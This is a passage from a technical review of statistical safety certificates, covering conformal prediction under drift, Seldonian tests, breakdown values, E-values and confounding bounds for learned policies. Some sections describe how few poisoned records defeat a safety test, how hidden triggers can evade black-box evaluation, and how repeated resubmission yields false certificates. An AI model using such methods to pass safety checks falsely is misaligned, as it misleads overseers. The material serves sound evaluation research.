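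The collapse depends on the assessor's initial beliefs, which in this example exclude failure rates far below the target. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that doubt about independence does much less damage if the assessor thinks the software might have no faults. That possibility is easier to argue for with a short program than with a neural network. Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), covers test records that include failures. The assessor can detect dependence in such records by counting how often one failure directly follows another.

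### Data that drift

In deployment, exchangeability often fails because conditions change over time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on how much coverage this can cost. Their version of conformal prediction gives each past case $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which the developer must fix without looking at the data. Then

$$\text{lost coverage} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

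Here $Z$ is the sequence of past cases followed by the new one, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new case and case $i$ swapped. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ measures how much the swap changes the distribution of the sequence. If the data are exchangeable, the distance is zero and the full guarantee holds whatever the weights. If the cases are independent but their distribution changes, the distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case.

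Suppose a developer has one case from each of the last 100 days, the cases are independent, and the distribution shifts by at most 0.001 per day in total variation distance. The distance in the formula for a case $k$ days old is then at most $0.002k$. With equal weights, coverage falls by at most 0.10, so a nominal 90 percent interval is only guaranteed to cover 80 percent. If the weight falls by 5 percent per day of age, the loss is at most 0.037 and the guarantee is 86.3 percent.

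Discounting old cases reduces the sum of the weights from 100 to about 19. The method then gives a share of $1/(1+\sum w_i)$, or about 5 percent, to the possibility that the new error is larger than any seen before, so it can't give a finite interval with nominal coverage above 95 percent. For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the weights would have to add up to at least 999, which would require a much larger number of recent cases. When drift is fast, there may be too few recent cases to certify such a low rate this way.

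On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its target of 90 percent coverage for a long period, while the weighted version stayed close to it. But a developer can't measure the distances in the bound directly from the data, so they need some other reason to believe the distances are small. The true loss of coverage can also be much smaller than the bound. Barber and colleagues proved a tighter bound that compares only the model's errors, so changes in the features don't count unless they affect those errors.

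A loss of one percentage point matters little for 90 percent coverage but a lot for a safety certificate. By the definition of total variation distance, the failure rate in deployment can exceed the rate in tests by up to the distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.01, a certificate for at most 1 failure in 1,000 guarantees only at most 11 in 1,000 in deployment.

### Correcting for a known change

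An evaluator who knows what will change can correct for it instead of allowing for the worst case. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian test by Giguere and colleagues for a population whose demographic proportions will change. The user supplies either the new proportions or a range for each. Suppose up to 30 percent of customers' car trips will be in snow, and tests show that the car's failure rate is at most 4 percent in snow and 0.1 percent on clear roads. The overall failure rate is then at most 1.27 percent, however rarely it snowed during testing. This assumes that the failure rate in snow will be the same in deployment as in the tests.

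Sometimes the new policy itself causes the change by choosing different actions from the old one. The evaluator can then reweight the old records. If the old policy chose an action in 10 percent of cases and the new one would choose it in 30 percent, each record of that action counts three times. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, which keeps the new policy close to the old, safe one. It uses conformal calibration on the old policy's records to find the loosest limit that keeps average harm within the user's tolerance.

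The developer can calculate this shift exactly because they know both policies' probabilities. The method still assumes that the environment stays the same, which would be false if users started asking riskier questions once a model became more helpful. The weights can also be wrong if people chose the logged actions for reasons that nobody recorded.

### Corrupted records

Reweighting makes a certificate more sensitive to bad data. For a policy that acts over many steps, a record's weight is the product of the ratios between the new and old policies' probabilities of taking the recorded action at each step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, that record gets a weight of about a million and can dominate the average.

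In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) measured how few false records would let a policy worse than the current one pass the safety test. They used a small navigation task and a simulation of diabetes treatment, each with 1,500 genuine records, and chose the false records to do as much damage as possible. On both tasks, 49 false records were enough when the test used the standard estimate, and one was enough when it used a common variant that rescales the weights to reduce noise.

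Random errors would usually do less damage. But 49 records are only about 3 percent of the data, and Ozisik and Thomas note that one morning with a misconfigured insulin pump could produce that many. A bound based on a simple count of failures is much less fragile. If one of 3,000 apparently clean runs was really a failure, the correct bound is 0.16 percent instead of 0.10 percent.

Their fix, an algorithm called Panacea, caps the weights. The developer states how many records might be corrupt and how much they may inflate the result, and the algorithm calculates the cap from these numbers. In the diabetes simulation, with the rescaled weights and the strictest setting, it took 65 false records instead of one to break the test. The cap can also lower the estimate for a better policy, so the developer keeps the old policy more often. The guarantee also depends on the stated number of corrupt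 records, which the developer has to justify.

### Conditions that are rare in tests and common in use

A system may fail only under a condition that tests rarely include. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives two examples, a self-driving car whose owner lives in a snowy region and a language model whose users often write toxic prompts. Let $q$ be the share of test runs with the condition, $r$ the share of deployment runs with it, and $L$ how much the condition raises the failure rate.

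The argument compares a system that is safe everywhere with one that fails more often under the condition. If the condition never occurs in $N$ independent test runs, which has probability $(1-q)^N$, the two systems produce the same results. No estimate can be right for both, and for at least one of them the expected error in the estimated deployment risk is at least

$$\frac{rL}{4}\,(1-q)^N.$$

Suppose it snows on 1 in 10,000 test trips but on every trip that a particular customer takes, and the car always fails in snow. After 3,000 test trips, there is a 74 percent chance that the tests included no snow at all. Any estimate of this customer's risk will then be wrong by at least 18.5 percentage points on average for one of the two possible cars. (A slightly tighter proof doubles that figure.)

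If a condition occurs in 1 in 1,000 test runs, it takes 2,996 runs to have a 95 percent chance of encountering it at least once. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about as many runs. Such a certificate can therefore be true even if the system always fails under a condition that makes up less than a thousandth of the test runs.

An evaluator who suspects that snow matters can test in snow, but can't plan a test for a condition nobody has thought of, such as an obscure feature of a prompt. Srivastava proves that if the triggering inputs are scattered unpredictably, even an evaluator who chooses each test based on earlier results can't find them efficiently. In that construction, however, the triggers are on average as rare in use as in tests, so the guaranteed error is tiny. To make triggers common in use but still hidden from evaluators, Srivastava assumes that whoever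 supplies the inputs in deployment has a secret key that the evaluator lacks. These are worst cases, and they don't imply that ordinary models behave this way. Unrepresentative tests can miss failures even without a secret key, as in the snow example.

The system can also change after testing. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues that tests of a language model's outputs cannot guarantee good behaviour after an update. A certificate based on such tests therefore covers only the tested version.

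### When most of the issued certificates are wrong

Most of the certificates a method issues can be false even if all its assumptions are true. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) found this with a method that certifies training data. The method selects recorded episodes that appear safe, then tests the selection using safety labels on 200 episodes drawn at random from all the data. It issues a certificate if the test shows, at δ = 0.1, that at most 25 percent of the selected episodes are unsafe, and refuses otherwise.

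Haroon and Fleming repeated the random draw 2,000 times for each combination of task, training run and sample size. The probability of issuing a false certificate never exceeded 7.8 percent, so the guarantee held. But on one task, which used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1 percent of draws, and all of those certificates were false.

Both results are possible because the guarantee limits how often the method issues a certificate that is false, and a refusal counts as a success. Someone who sees a certificate wants to know how likely it is to be false given that the method issued it. The guarantee only implies that

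$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{issued}) \le \frac{\delta}{P(\text{issued})}.$$

If the method issues certificates in 80 percent of draws, at most 12.5 percent of them are false. If it issues them in 5 percent of draws, the formula gives 200 percent, so all of them could be false.

Seldonian tests have the same property, because they count "No Solution Found" as safe. Suppose a laboratory submits 1,000 policies that are all slightly too harmful, with δ = 0.1. About 100 may pass, and all 100 certificates would be false. The usual reading of 95 percent confidence, that at most about one certificate in twenty is wrong, applies only if the laboratory publishes every bound it calculates, including those that fail to show a policy is safe. At the same δ, a developer who keeps revising an unsafe policy without making it safe, and tests each version on fresh data, has up to a 65 percent chance of passing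 at least once in ten attempts.

Haroon and Fleming therefore suggest reporting how often the method would issue a certificate, which they estimate from the same 200 labels. For a Seldonian test, a developer could report how many policies failed before one passed.

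## How do statistics and engineering report how much violation a conclusion can bear?

Statisticians and engineers report a breakdown value, the largest violation of an assumption at which a conclusion still holds. They measure the size of the violation with a number called a sensitivity parameter. For example, the designers of an autopilot might report that the aircraft stays stable as long as its rudder responds no more than twice as strongly as they assumed. The breakdown value doesn't show how strongly the rudder actually responds.

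In statistics, most of these methods come from studies that did not assign treatment at random. Such studies usually assume no unmeasured confounder, meaning no unrecorded variable that affects both who gets the treatment and what happens to them. This assumption concerns something missing from the data, as does the assumption that two safeguards are independent when an engineer tested them separately.

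### Smoking and lung cancer

By the 1950s, several studies had found far more lung cancer among smokers than among nonsmokers. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. *Smoking and lung cancer* (Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, 1959, reprinted in 2009) responded and calculated how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to explain the difference.

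Ye and Zhao (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis*, a set of lecture slides, reproduce the argument, which uses an imaginary "hormone X". Suppose smoking is harmless and only the hormone matters. A share $p_1$ of smokers and a share $p_0$ of nonsmokers produce it, and the risk of cancer is $r_1$ with the hormone and $r_0$ without it. The risk ratio between smokers and nonsmokers is then

$$RR = \frac{p_1 r_1 + (1-p_1)\,r_0}{p_0 r_1 + (1-p_0)\,r_0} \;\le\; \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

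The two sides are equal when nobody gets cancer without the hormone. If smokers have nine times the risk of nonsmokers, the hormone must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 60 percent of smokers produced it, at most 6.7 percent of nonsmokers could. In one British study, heavy smokers died of lung cancer at about 24 times the rate of nonsmokers, so even if every heavy smoker had Fisher's gene, at most about one nonsmoker in 24 could have it.

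The hormone must also raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold. According to *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023), Cornfield proved only the first condition, though people often credit him with both.

The inequality alone doesn't rule out a hidden cause. Cornfield and colleagues also had to point out that nobody had found or suggested one so closely associated with lung cancer, and they drew on experimental evidence.

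### How much hidden bias would change the result?

Paul Rosenbaum turned this reasoning into a general method, which he reviews in *Design Sensitivity in Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum, 2004). His sensitivity parameter Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which the odds of treatment may differ between two people with the same measured characteristics. A Γ of 1 means there is no hidden bias, while a Γ of 2 means that something nobody recorded could make one person's odds of treatment up to twice the other's.

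The calculation is simple when researchers match each treated person with a similar untreated one. Without hidden bias, each member of a pair had an equal chance of being the treated one. With hidden bias of at most Γ, that chance lies between $1/(1+\Gamma)$ and $\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)$.

Suppose researchers suspect that a drug causes heart attacks. In 100 of their pairs, exactly one person had a heart attack, and in 70 of those it was the one who took the drug. The p-value is the probability of a count of at least 70 if the drug has no effect. For each Γ, the researchers calculate the worst case, in which hidden bias always made the person who was going to have the heart attack more likely to take the drug:

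| Γ | Largest probability that the person with the heart attack took the drug | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.025 |
| 1.6 | 61.5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.28 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result fails at a Γ of about 1.6. *On sensitivity value of pair-matched observational studies* (Zhao, 2017) calls this number the sensitivity value and compares it to a p-value. A p-value addresses the objection that a result "might be bad luck", while the sensitivity value addresses the objection that it "might be bias".

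Studies differ widely in how much bias their conclusions can bear. Rosenbaum reports that a study of heavy smoking and lung cancer is sensitive only to very large biases, around Γ = 6, while a study linking coffee to heart attacks is sensitive at Γ = 1.3. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) studies Chilean pupils who had to repeat a school year, and its conclusion about later repetition holds for a difference in odds of up to 34 percent.

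More data increase this tolerance only up to a point. With the same 70 percent in 10,000 pairs instead of 100, the drug result would fail at 2.25. No amount of data could raise that above 2.33 (0.7/0.3), because hidden bias of that size would produce the 70 percent by itself. Rosenbaum calls this limit the design sensitivity, and researchers can raise it by designing the study differently. In one of his examples, combining three outcomes that the treatment should affect raised it from 2.82 to 3.48.

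### The confounding E-value

Γ limits only how strongly the confounder is related to the treatment. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, use its relation to the outcome as well. (Their E-value has nothing to do with the e-values in betting-based statistical tests.) Let $a$ be the factor by which the confounder is more common in one treatment group than in the other, and let $b$ be the factor by which it raises the risk of the outcome. The most that it can inflate a risk ratio is

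$$B = \frac{ab}{a+b-1}.$$

One of their examples is a study of infant deaths from respiratory infection. Babies who got only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die as babies who got only breast milk. The study adjusted for income, education and several other variables, but not for whether the mother smoked. If smoking was twice as common among the mothers who used formula and quadrupled the risk of death, then $B$ is 1.6, and a risk ratio of about 2.4 remains.

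The confounding E-value is the strength at which the confounder could explain the whole association if $a$ and $b$ were equal. Setting both to $E$ and $B$ to the observed risk ratio gives $E^2 = RR\,(2E-1)$, whose relevant solution is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

For a risk ratio of 3.9, the E-value is $3.9 + \sqrt{3.9 \times 2.9} = 7.26$. VanderWeele and Ding recommend repeating the calculation for the confidence limit closest to 1. That limit is 1.8 in this study, with an E-value of 3.0. A much weaker confounder could therefore make the data compatible with no effect, even if it couldn't explain the whole estimate.

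With an E-value of 7.26, one of the confounder's two associations can be weaker than 7.26 if the other is stronger. For example, a confounder that was 4.5 times as common in one group would be enough to explain away the result if it also raised the risk of death about 23-fold. Both associations must exceed 3.9, as in Cornfield's argument, and at least one must be 7.26 or more.

The E-value can also rank studies differently from the p-value. One estimate in the paper links breastfeeding to a 20 percent lower risk of childhood leukemia, with a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8. Another links it to halved odds of ovarian cancer in mothers, with a p-value of 0.006 and an E-value of 3.4. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the leukemia result than for the ovarian cancer result, but a weaker confounder could explain it.

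### From no violation to no assumption

In 1990, the economist Charles Manski asked what data show if researchers make no assumption about confounding at all. Let $A$ be 1 for people who got the treatment and $Y$ be 1 for people with the outcome. If everyone had been treated, the share with the outcome would lie between

$$P(Y=1, A=1) \quad\text{and}\quad P(Y=1, A=1) + P(A=0),$$

because nobody knows what would have happened to the untreated people. The same reasoning applies if nobody had been treated, and the unknown share is then $P(A=1)$. The bounds on the treatment's effect are therefore always exactly 1 apart, on a scale from −1 to 1, and they always include zero. Like the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds on joint failure, they are safe but often say little.

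Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, proposed a way to cover the cases between these bounds and the full assumption. The sensitivity parameter θ is the largest share of the population for which the assumption may fail, ranging from 0 (it holds for everyone) to 1 (it is dropped entirely). For each value in between, the method computes the lowest and highest effects compatible with the data. The breakdown value is the θ at which the sign of the effect becomes uncertain. The method covers several kinds of causal assumption, but variables must be discrete or divided into categories.

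Duarte applied it to a claim that a university degree, compared with A-levels (the exams at the end of school), made British voters less likely to support Brexit. If there is no confounding, the estimated effect is −10.3 percentage points. With no assumption about confounding, the bounds on the effect run from −56.8 to +43.2 points. The effect stays negative as long as unrestricted confounding is limited to less than about 6.5 percent of the population, or 5.75 percent after allowing for sampling error.

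A second example comes from an American experiment in which randomly chosen people received letters threatening to tell their neighbours whether they voted. Researchers used it to test whether voting is a habit. They estimated that voting in one election made people 12.4 percentage points more likely to vote in a later one. This relies on two assumptions:

- The letters kept nobody at home who would otherwise have voted in the first election.
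- They affected voting in the later election only by getting people to vote in the first.

The estimate fails if either assumption is false for about 1 percent of people, even though the study was randomized and had 17 times as many people as the Brexit study. The letters raised turnout in the later election by only about 1 percentage point overall, so the few people for whom an assumption is false could account for the whole increase.

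The two assumptions have the same breakdown value, but a violation of that size is much easier to believe for the second. It requires only that 1 percent of people voted later because they still remembered the letter. For the first, about 1 percent of people would have to stay home out of defiance and then vote in the later election because they had stayed home.

### Two assumptions at once

Separate breakdown values for two assumptions don't show what happens when both are false. Suppose a drug appears to raise the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, but confounding and errors in doctors' records could each account for some of this. If the two biases add up, either alone could reach 10 points before the conclusion failed, but 6 points of each would also overturn it, because together they make 12.

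Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, therefore plot the violation of one assumption against the violation of another. The breakdown frontier is the boundary between the combinations where the conclusion holds and those where it may fail. In the drug example, it is a straight line from 10 points of confounding to 10 points of recording errors, but in general it can be curved.

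The paper's example estimates the share of people a treatment helps. It assumes that treatment is assigned as if at random, and that people's outcomes would rank in the same order with the treatment as without it, which is called rank invariance. The second assumption is needed because nobody is observed both with and without treatment. If half of patients recover with a drug and 40 percent recover without it, the drug might help 10 percent of them and harm nobody, or help half and harm 40 percent. Similarly, an engineer who knows only the separate failure rates of two safeguards can't tell how often both fail together.

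The method has two practical difficulties. For each violation, researchers have to choose a scale that readers can interpret, which Masten and Poirier admit "is not easy". A frontier for five assumptions also can't be drawn on a page, because each further assumption adds a dimension, as *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026) notes in an application to measures of technical efficiency.

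### Margins in control engineering

For decades, control engineers have reported how much error in their models a controller can tolerate. A feedback controller, such as an autopilot, measures how far a system is from where it should be and corrects the difference. Engineers design the controller using a model of the system, and if the model is wrong, the corrections can overshoot by more each time, making the system unstable.

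The gain margin is the factor by which the system's response can be stronger or weaker than in the model before this happens. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate at the frequency where it neither amplifies nor weakens a signal, measured in degrees, with 360 degrees to a cycle. If that frequency is one cycle per second, a phase margin of 45 degrees allows an unmodelled delay of an eighth of a second. A common rule of thumb is a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of 30 to 60 degrees.

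A controller can be optimal for its model and still have almost no margin for error in that model. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller minimizes a cost for a linear system with random disturbances and noisy measurements, using those measurements to estimate the system's state. Engineers already knew that if the controller can measure the whole state directly, the optimal design stays stable whenever the system responds at least half as strongly as modelled, and has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers, which have to estimate the state, have no guaranteed margins.

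He proved this with an unstable system that has only two state variables. Let $m$ be the true strength of the actuator divided by its strength in the model. One condition for stability is

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{fd},$$

where $f$ measures how strongly the controller reacts to its estimate and $d$ how strongly it updates the estimate after each measurement. Both are optimal for the costs and noise levels that the designer specified, and for some specifications both are very large. If each is 10, the system becomes unstable once the actuator is more than 1 percent stronger than the model assumes, or about 7 percent weaker. If the controller could measure both variables directly, the same $f$ would tolerate any stronger actuator and one up to 80 percent weaker. Many LQG controllers have comfortable margins, but Doyle's example means that an engineer has to check each design.

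Margins also have the problem that breakdown frontiers solve, because margins measured one at a time can miss the effect of several errors together. A textbook example is a spinning satellite with two actuators. If either actuator is exactly as strong as modelled, the satellite stays stable when the other has any strength above zero, so each margin is correct and excellent. But if one actuator is 10 percent stronger than modelled and the other 10 percent weaker, the satellite becomes unstable.

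### When is a tolerance large enough?

A control engineer can usually judge whether a margin is large enough because the manufacturer can measure how much actuators vary, but an epidemiologist has no such measurement for an unmeasured confounder. This is the central criticism in *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies* (Ioannidis, Tan and Blum, 2019). Researchers can calculate an E-value without thinking about any actual confounder, and since it depends only on the risk ratio, it adds no information about the data.

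The same three researchers then surveyed 87 papers that reported E-values, in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (2020). Only 19 compared the E-values with the strength of confounding expected in their field. The median E-value was 1.82 where a paper's authors thought confounding was unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it was likely. The E-values seem to have had little influence on the authors' conclusions.

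People misread Rosenbaum's Γ in similar ways. *The Contribution of the Internet to Promoting Mental Health for Older Adults*, a survey study in China, treats Γ = 2 as the threshold for claiming that a study "is free of hidden bias". Its result fails at a Γ between 2.2 and 2.4, so the paper calls it robust. But Γ doesn't measure how much hidden bias there is. If unrecorded differences in health tripled some people's odds of using the internet, this result could be entirely due to bias.

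A low tolerance is also easy to misread. A confounder as strong as the E-value could fully explain an association only in the worst case, and a rare confounder of that strength would explain less of it. VanderWeele and Ding also warn that the same E-value can mean different things in different studies. An E-value of 2.5 is more reassuring in a study that adjusted for income, education, occupation and wealth than in one that adjusted only for college education, because any remaining confounder would need an effect separate from all four of those factors.

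One reply to the objection is to use variables the study measured as the benchmark. Hosman, Hansen and Holland (2009) call this benchmarking in *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits*. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) developed it in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*. They measure a confounder's strength by how much of the remaining variation in the treatment and in the outcome it explains, after accounting for the measured variables. Their robustness value is the share of each that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero.

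Their example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, which suggests that people injured in attacks became more supportive of peace. The robustness value is 13.9 percent. This number is hard to judge on its own, so they compare possible confounders with gender, one of the strongest measured predictors. Being female explains about 12 percent of the remaining variation in attitudes but less than 1 percent of that in injuries. A confounder as strong as gender would reduce the estimated effect from 0.097 to 0.075, and one three times as strong would still leave 0.030. A critic who thinks the true effect is zero would therefore have to name a confounder more than three times as strong as gender. Cinelli and Hazlett argue that this is difficult, because the attackers targeted whole villages and singled out few people other than women within them.

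The comparison helps only if the unmeasured confounder resembles the measured variables. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that there is no inherent reason to expect this, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) cautions that benchmarking can't rule out omitted confounders. If a study recorded only trivial variables, almost any tolerance would look generous. There are also many ways to define "as strong as", and *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that each leads to a different robustness check. Researchers therefore still have to judge directly how large a bias is plausible, as *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) acknowledges in its review of open problems in causal inference.

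*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) covers studies that compare a group before and after a change with a group that had no change. These studies assume parallel trends, meaning that the gap between the groups would have stayed constant without the change. Rambachan and Roth use the gap's drift before the change as a benchmark. They allow it to drift afterwards by at most $M$ times its largest earlier drift between two periods. The breakdown value is the $M$ at which the conclusion fails.

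Suppose a region lowers its speed limit and a neighbouring one doesn't. Before the change, the difference between their annual road deaths never moved by more than 2 in a year. In the first year afterwards, it moved by 6 in favour of the region with the lower limit. Ignoring sampling error, the breakdown value is 3, because the regions would have to drift apart three times as fast as their previous maximum to explain the improvement. If the improvement is still 6 after two years, the breakdown value falls to 1.5, because drift has had twice as long to accumulate. The past is a poor benchmark if something else changed at the same time, such as a new motorway that took traffic off the region's roads.

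## Can such a tolerance be computed for a learned policy?

Evaluators can compute a tolerance for many certificates, sometimes with a line of algebra. This is harder for policies that act over many steps, because the tolerance then depends on further structural assumptions, such as whether a hidden cause lasts from one step to the next.

The breakdown value of a certificate is the largest violation η of an assumption at which the policy still meets its requirement in the worst case. Let $\mathcal{W}(\eta)$ be the set of worlds that violate the assumption by at most η, and let $p(w)$ be the policy's failure probability in world $w$. If the requirement is a failure probability of at most ε, the breakdown value is

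$$\eta^* = \max\Big\{\eta : \max_{w\in\mathcal{W}(\eta)} p(w) \le \varepsilon\Big\}.$$

With η = 0, the set contains only worlds where the assumption is true, as in the original certificate. Raising η adds worlds, so the worst case either stays the same or gets worse. The tolerance comes from the slack between what the certificate shows and what the user needs, so a certificate that only just meets its requirement usually has a breakdown value of zero.

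### Three breakdown values

Suppose two safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time, and the requirement is that both fail together in at most 0.1 percent of cases. With correlation ρ, the joint failure rate is $0.0001 + 0.0099\rho$, which reaches 0.001 at ρ = 0.091. The second safeguard then misses 10 percent of the cases that the first one misses. Real components often exceed this. The correlation was about 0.60 between Gottschalk and colleagues' neural networks and 0.92 between two agents running the same language model. More reliable safeguards tolerate more:

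| Each safeguard fails | Largest correlation that keeps joint failures at 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.031 |
| 1% | 0.091 |
| 0.5% | 0.196 |
| 0.1% | 1 (any dependence) |

In the last row, one safeguard meets the requirement by itself, so the certificate doesn't need independence.

The second calculation concerns a factored model with a discount factor of 0.99, so that values run from 0 to 100. Suppose the policy would still be acceptable if its true value were 5 lower than the model predicts. In the bound by Lu and colleagues, the structural term is $\gamma\Delta_P/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\Delta_P$ has to be the total variation distance. Setting this term to 5 gives

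$$\Delta_P = \frac{5 \times (0.01)^2}{0.99} \approx 0.0005.$$

The bound is not very pessimistic here. If a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down permanently, an unmodelled breakdown probability of 0.00053 per step is enough to lower its value by 5.

The power dips that stopped both cooling pumps about once in 1,000 steps correspond to a total variation distance of 0.002, about four times this tolerance. Ruling out a single unmodelled event with a probability of 0.0005 takes about 6,000 observations without that event in each state where it might happen.

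For the third calculation, suppose a conformal method certifies 95 percent coverage and the user needs 90 percent. With equal weights, the bound by Barber and colleagues limits the loss of coverage to the average total variation distance between the distributions of the data before and after the new case is swapped with an old one. Coverage therefore stays at or above 90 percent if that average is at most 0.05.

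For independent cases, that distance can be up to twice the difference between an old case and the new one, so a tolerance of 0.05 may allow a difference of only 0.025 per case. This doubling disappears if all test cases come from one distribution and all deployment cases from another. The loss is then at most the distance between the two distributions, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows, so that distance can be the full 0.05. According to the same paper, estimating this distance is impractical without knowing the densities of both distributions.

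The factored model's tolerance of 0.0005 applies to every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is about 100 steps, so errors of that size add up to about the same as the conformal method's tolerance of 0.05.

### Logged data with unrecorded confounders

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would work before anyone runs it, using records of decisions that someone else made, such as doctors' treatment choices. If the doctors acted on something they didn't write down, the estimate can be wrong no matter how many records there are. The natural sensitivity parameter is Rosenbaum's Γ, which limits how much the unrecorded information can change the odds of a decision.

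Suppose half of the patients in a hospital's records received a drug, and 80 percent of those survived. A new policy would give the drug to everyone. Nobody knows how the other half would have done with it, but their odds of survival must be within a factor of Γ of the 4 to 1 among treated patients. The survival rate under the new policy is therefore at least

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times \frac{4}{4+\Gamma}.$$

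Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, derived a bound that reduces to this formula in the hospital example. They compared it with a naive bound that simply divides the weight of every good outcome by Γ:

| Γ | Survival if everyone gets the drug | Naive lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 73% to 84% | 40% |
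| 5 | 62% to 88% | 16% |
| No limit | 40% to 90% | 0% |

For a required survival rate of 70 percent, the breakdown value is Γ = 2.67 with the better bound and 1.14 with the naive one. The naive bound is too low because it reduces the share of survivors without increasing the share of deaths, so the two no longer add up to 100 percent. The last row for the better bound is Manski's case, which assumes nothing about confounding. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) derives bounds for sequences of decisions that also hold under arbitrary confounding.

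Namkoong and colleagues tested their method on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared two policies that differ only in whether patients get antibiotics on arrival. In real hospitals, this decision may depend on unrecorded conditions, such as undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the diagnosis of sepsis. The simulated records contained strong confounding, with a true Γ of 5. The better bound showed that giving antibiotics on arrival was preferable for any Γ up to 5.6. The naive bound showed this only up to 1.75, so it could not support that conclusion at the true level of confounding.

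Such bounds can also expose a wrong conclusion. A simulation of speech therapy for autistic children compared two policies. One started with therapist-led sessions and added a speech-generating device for slow responders, while the other used the device throughout. In one version of the simulation, the first policy was worse, but confounding at Γ = 2 made the standard estimate rank it higher. The worst-case bound at Γ = 2 showed that confounding alone could explain its apparent advantage.

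Namkoong and colleagues assume that the confounder affects only one decision, and that the evaluator knows which one. They show why with an example in which treatment does nothing. Half of all patients will survive whatever happens, and the doctors can tell which ones. With Γ = 2, the doctors treat a patient who will survive on 59 percent of days and a patient who will die on 41 percent. An evaluator then uses the records to estimate survival under a policy of treating every day:

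| Days of treatment | Estimated survival, Γ = 1.2 | Estimated survival, Γ = 2 | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 61% | 85% | 50% |
| 10 | 71% | 97% | 50% |
| 20 | 86% | 99.9% | 50% |

These estimates come from unlimited data. Among patients treated every day, survivors outnumber the others by a factor of $\Gamma^{T/2}$ after $T$ days, so bias from even weak confounding eventually dominates the estimate.

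### Does the hidden cause last?

The error grows quickly in this example because the same hidden prognosis influences every decision. If each patient's prognosis were redrawn daily and only the last draw decided survival, the estimate at Γ = 2 would stay at 59 percent however long treatment lasted.

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) found useful bounds for policies that run indefinitely, with confounding at every step. Their bounds are sharp, meaning every value inside them fits the data and the assumptions. In one example, a system moves randomly between two states with rewards of 1 and 2, so its true average reward is 1.5. The old policy chose an action with probability 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the confounder, but in the records it appears to choose at random. This corresponds to Γ = 3, and the bounds for Γ = 3 contained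 the true average reward for every set of transition probabilities Kallus and Zhou tried.

The method needs a "memoryless" confounder, meaning that the ratio of how often the new and old policies visit a state must not depend on the confounder. Kallus and Zhou argue that without such a restriction, the bounds might have to be "exponentially conservative". A fixed trait, such as a patient's socio-economic status, does not in general meet this condition, although they write that it does. If the old policy treated richer patients more often and treatment improves health, richer patients were healthy more often in the records. A new policy that treats everyone alike would then change how often poorer patients are healthy by a different factor than for richer patients.

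*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) identified this assumption as the main reason earlier papers disagreed about how informative such bounds can be. If the confounder is redrawn independently at each step, the recorded states form an ordinary MDP with partly unknown transition probabilities, and a computer can find the worst case one step at a time. If the confounder persists, earlier states and actions carry information about it, so the recorded states are no longer Markov.

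He compared his bounds, which assume redrawing, with those of Namkoong and colleagues, which don't. Both allowed confounding only in the first step, and higher values are better:

| Task | Old policy | New policy, ignoring confounding | Worst case, confounder redrawn | Worst case, no such assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states, 5 steps | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 8 states, 4 steps | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
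| 22 states, 20 steps | −18.19 | −15.69 | −15.96 | −64.50 |
| 16 states, 8 steps | −0.50 | −0.36 | −0.41 | −2.39 |

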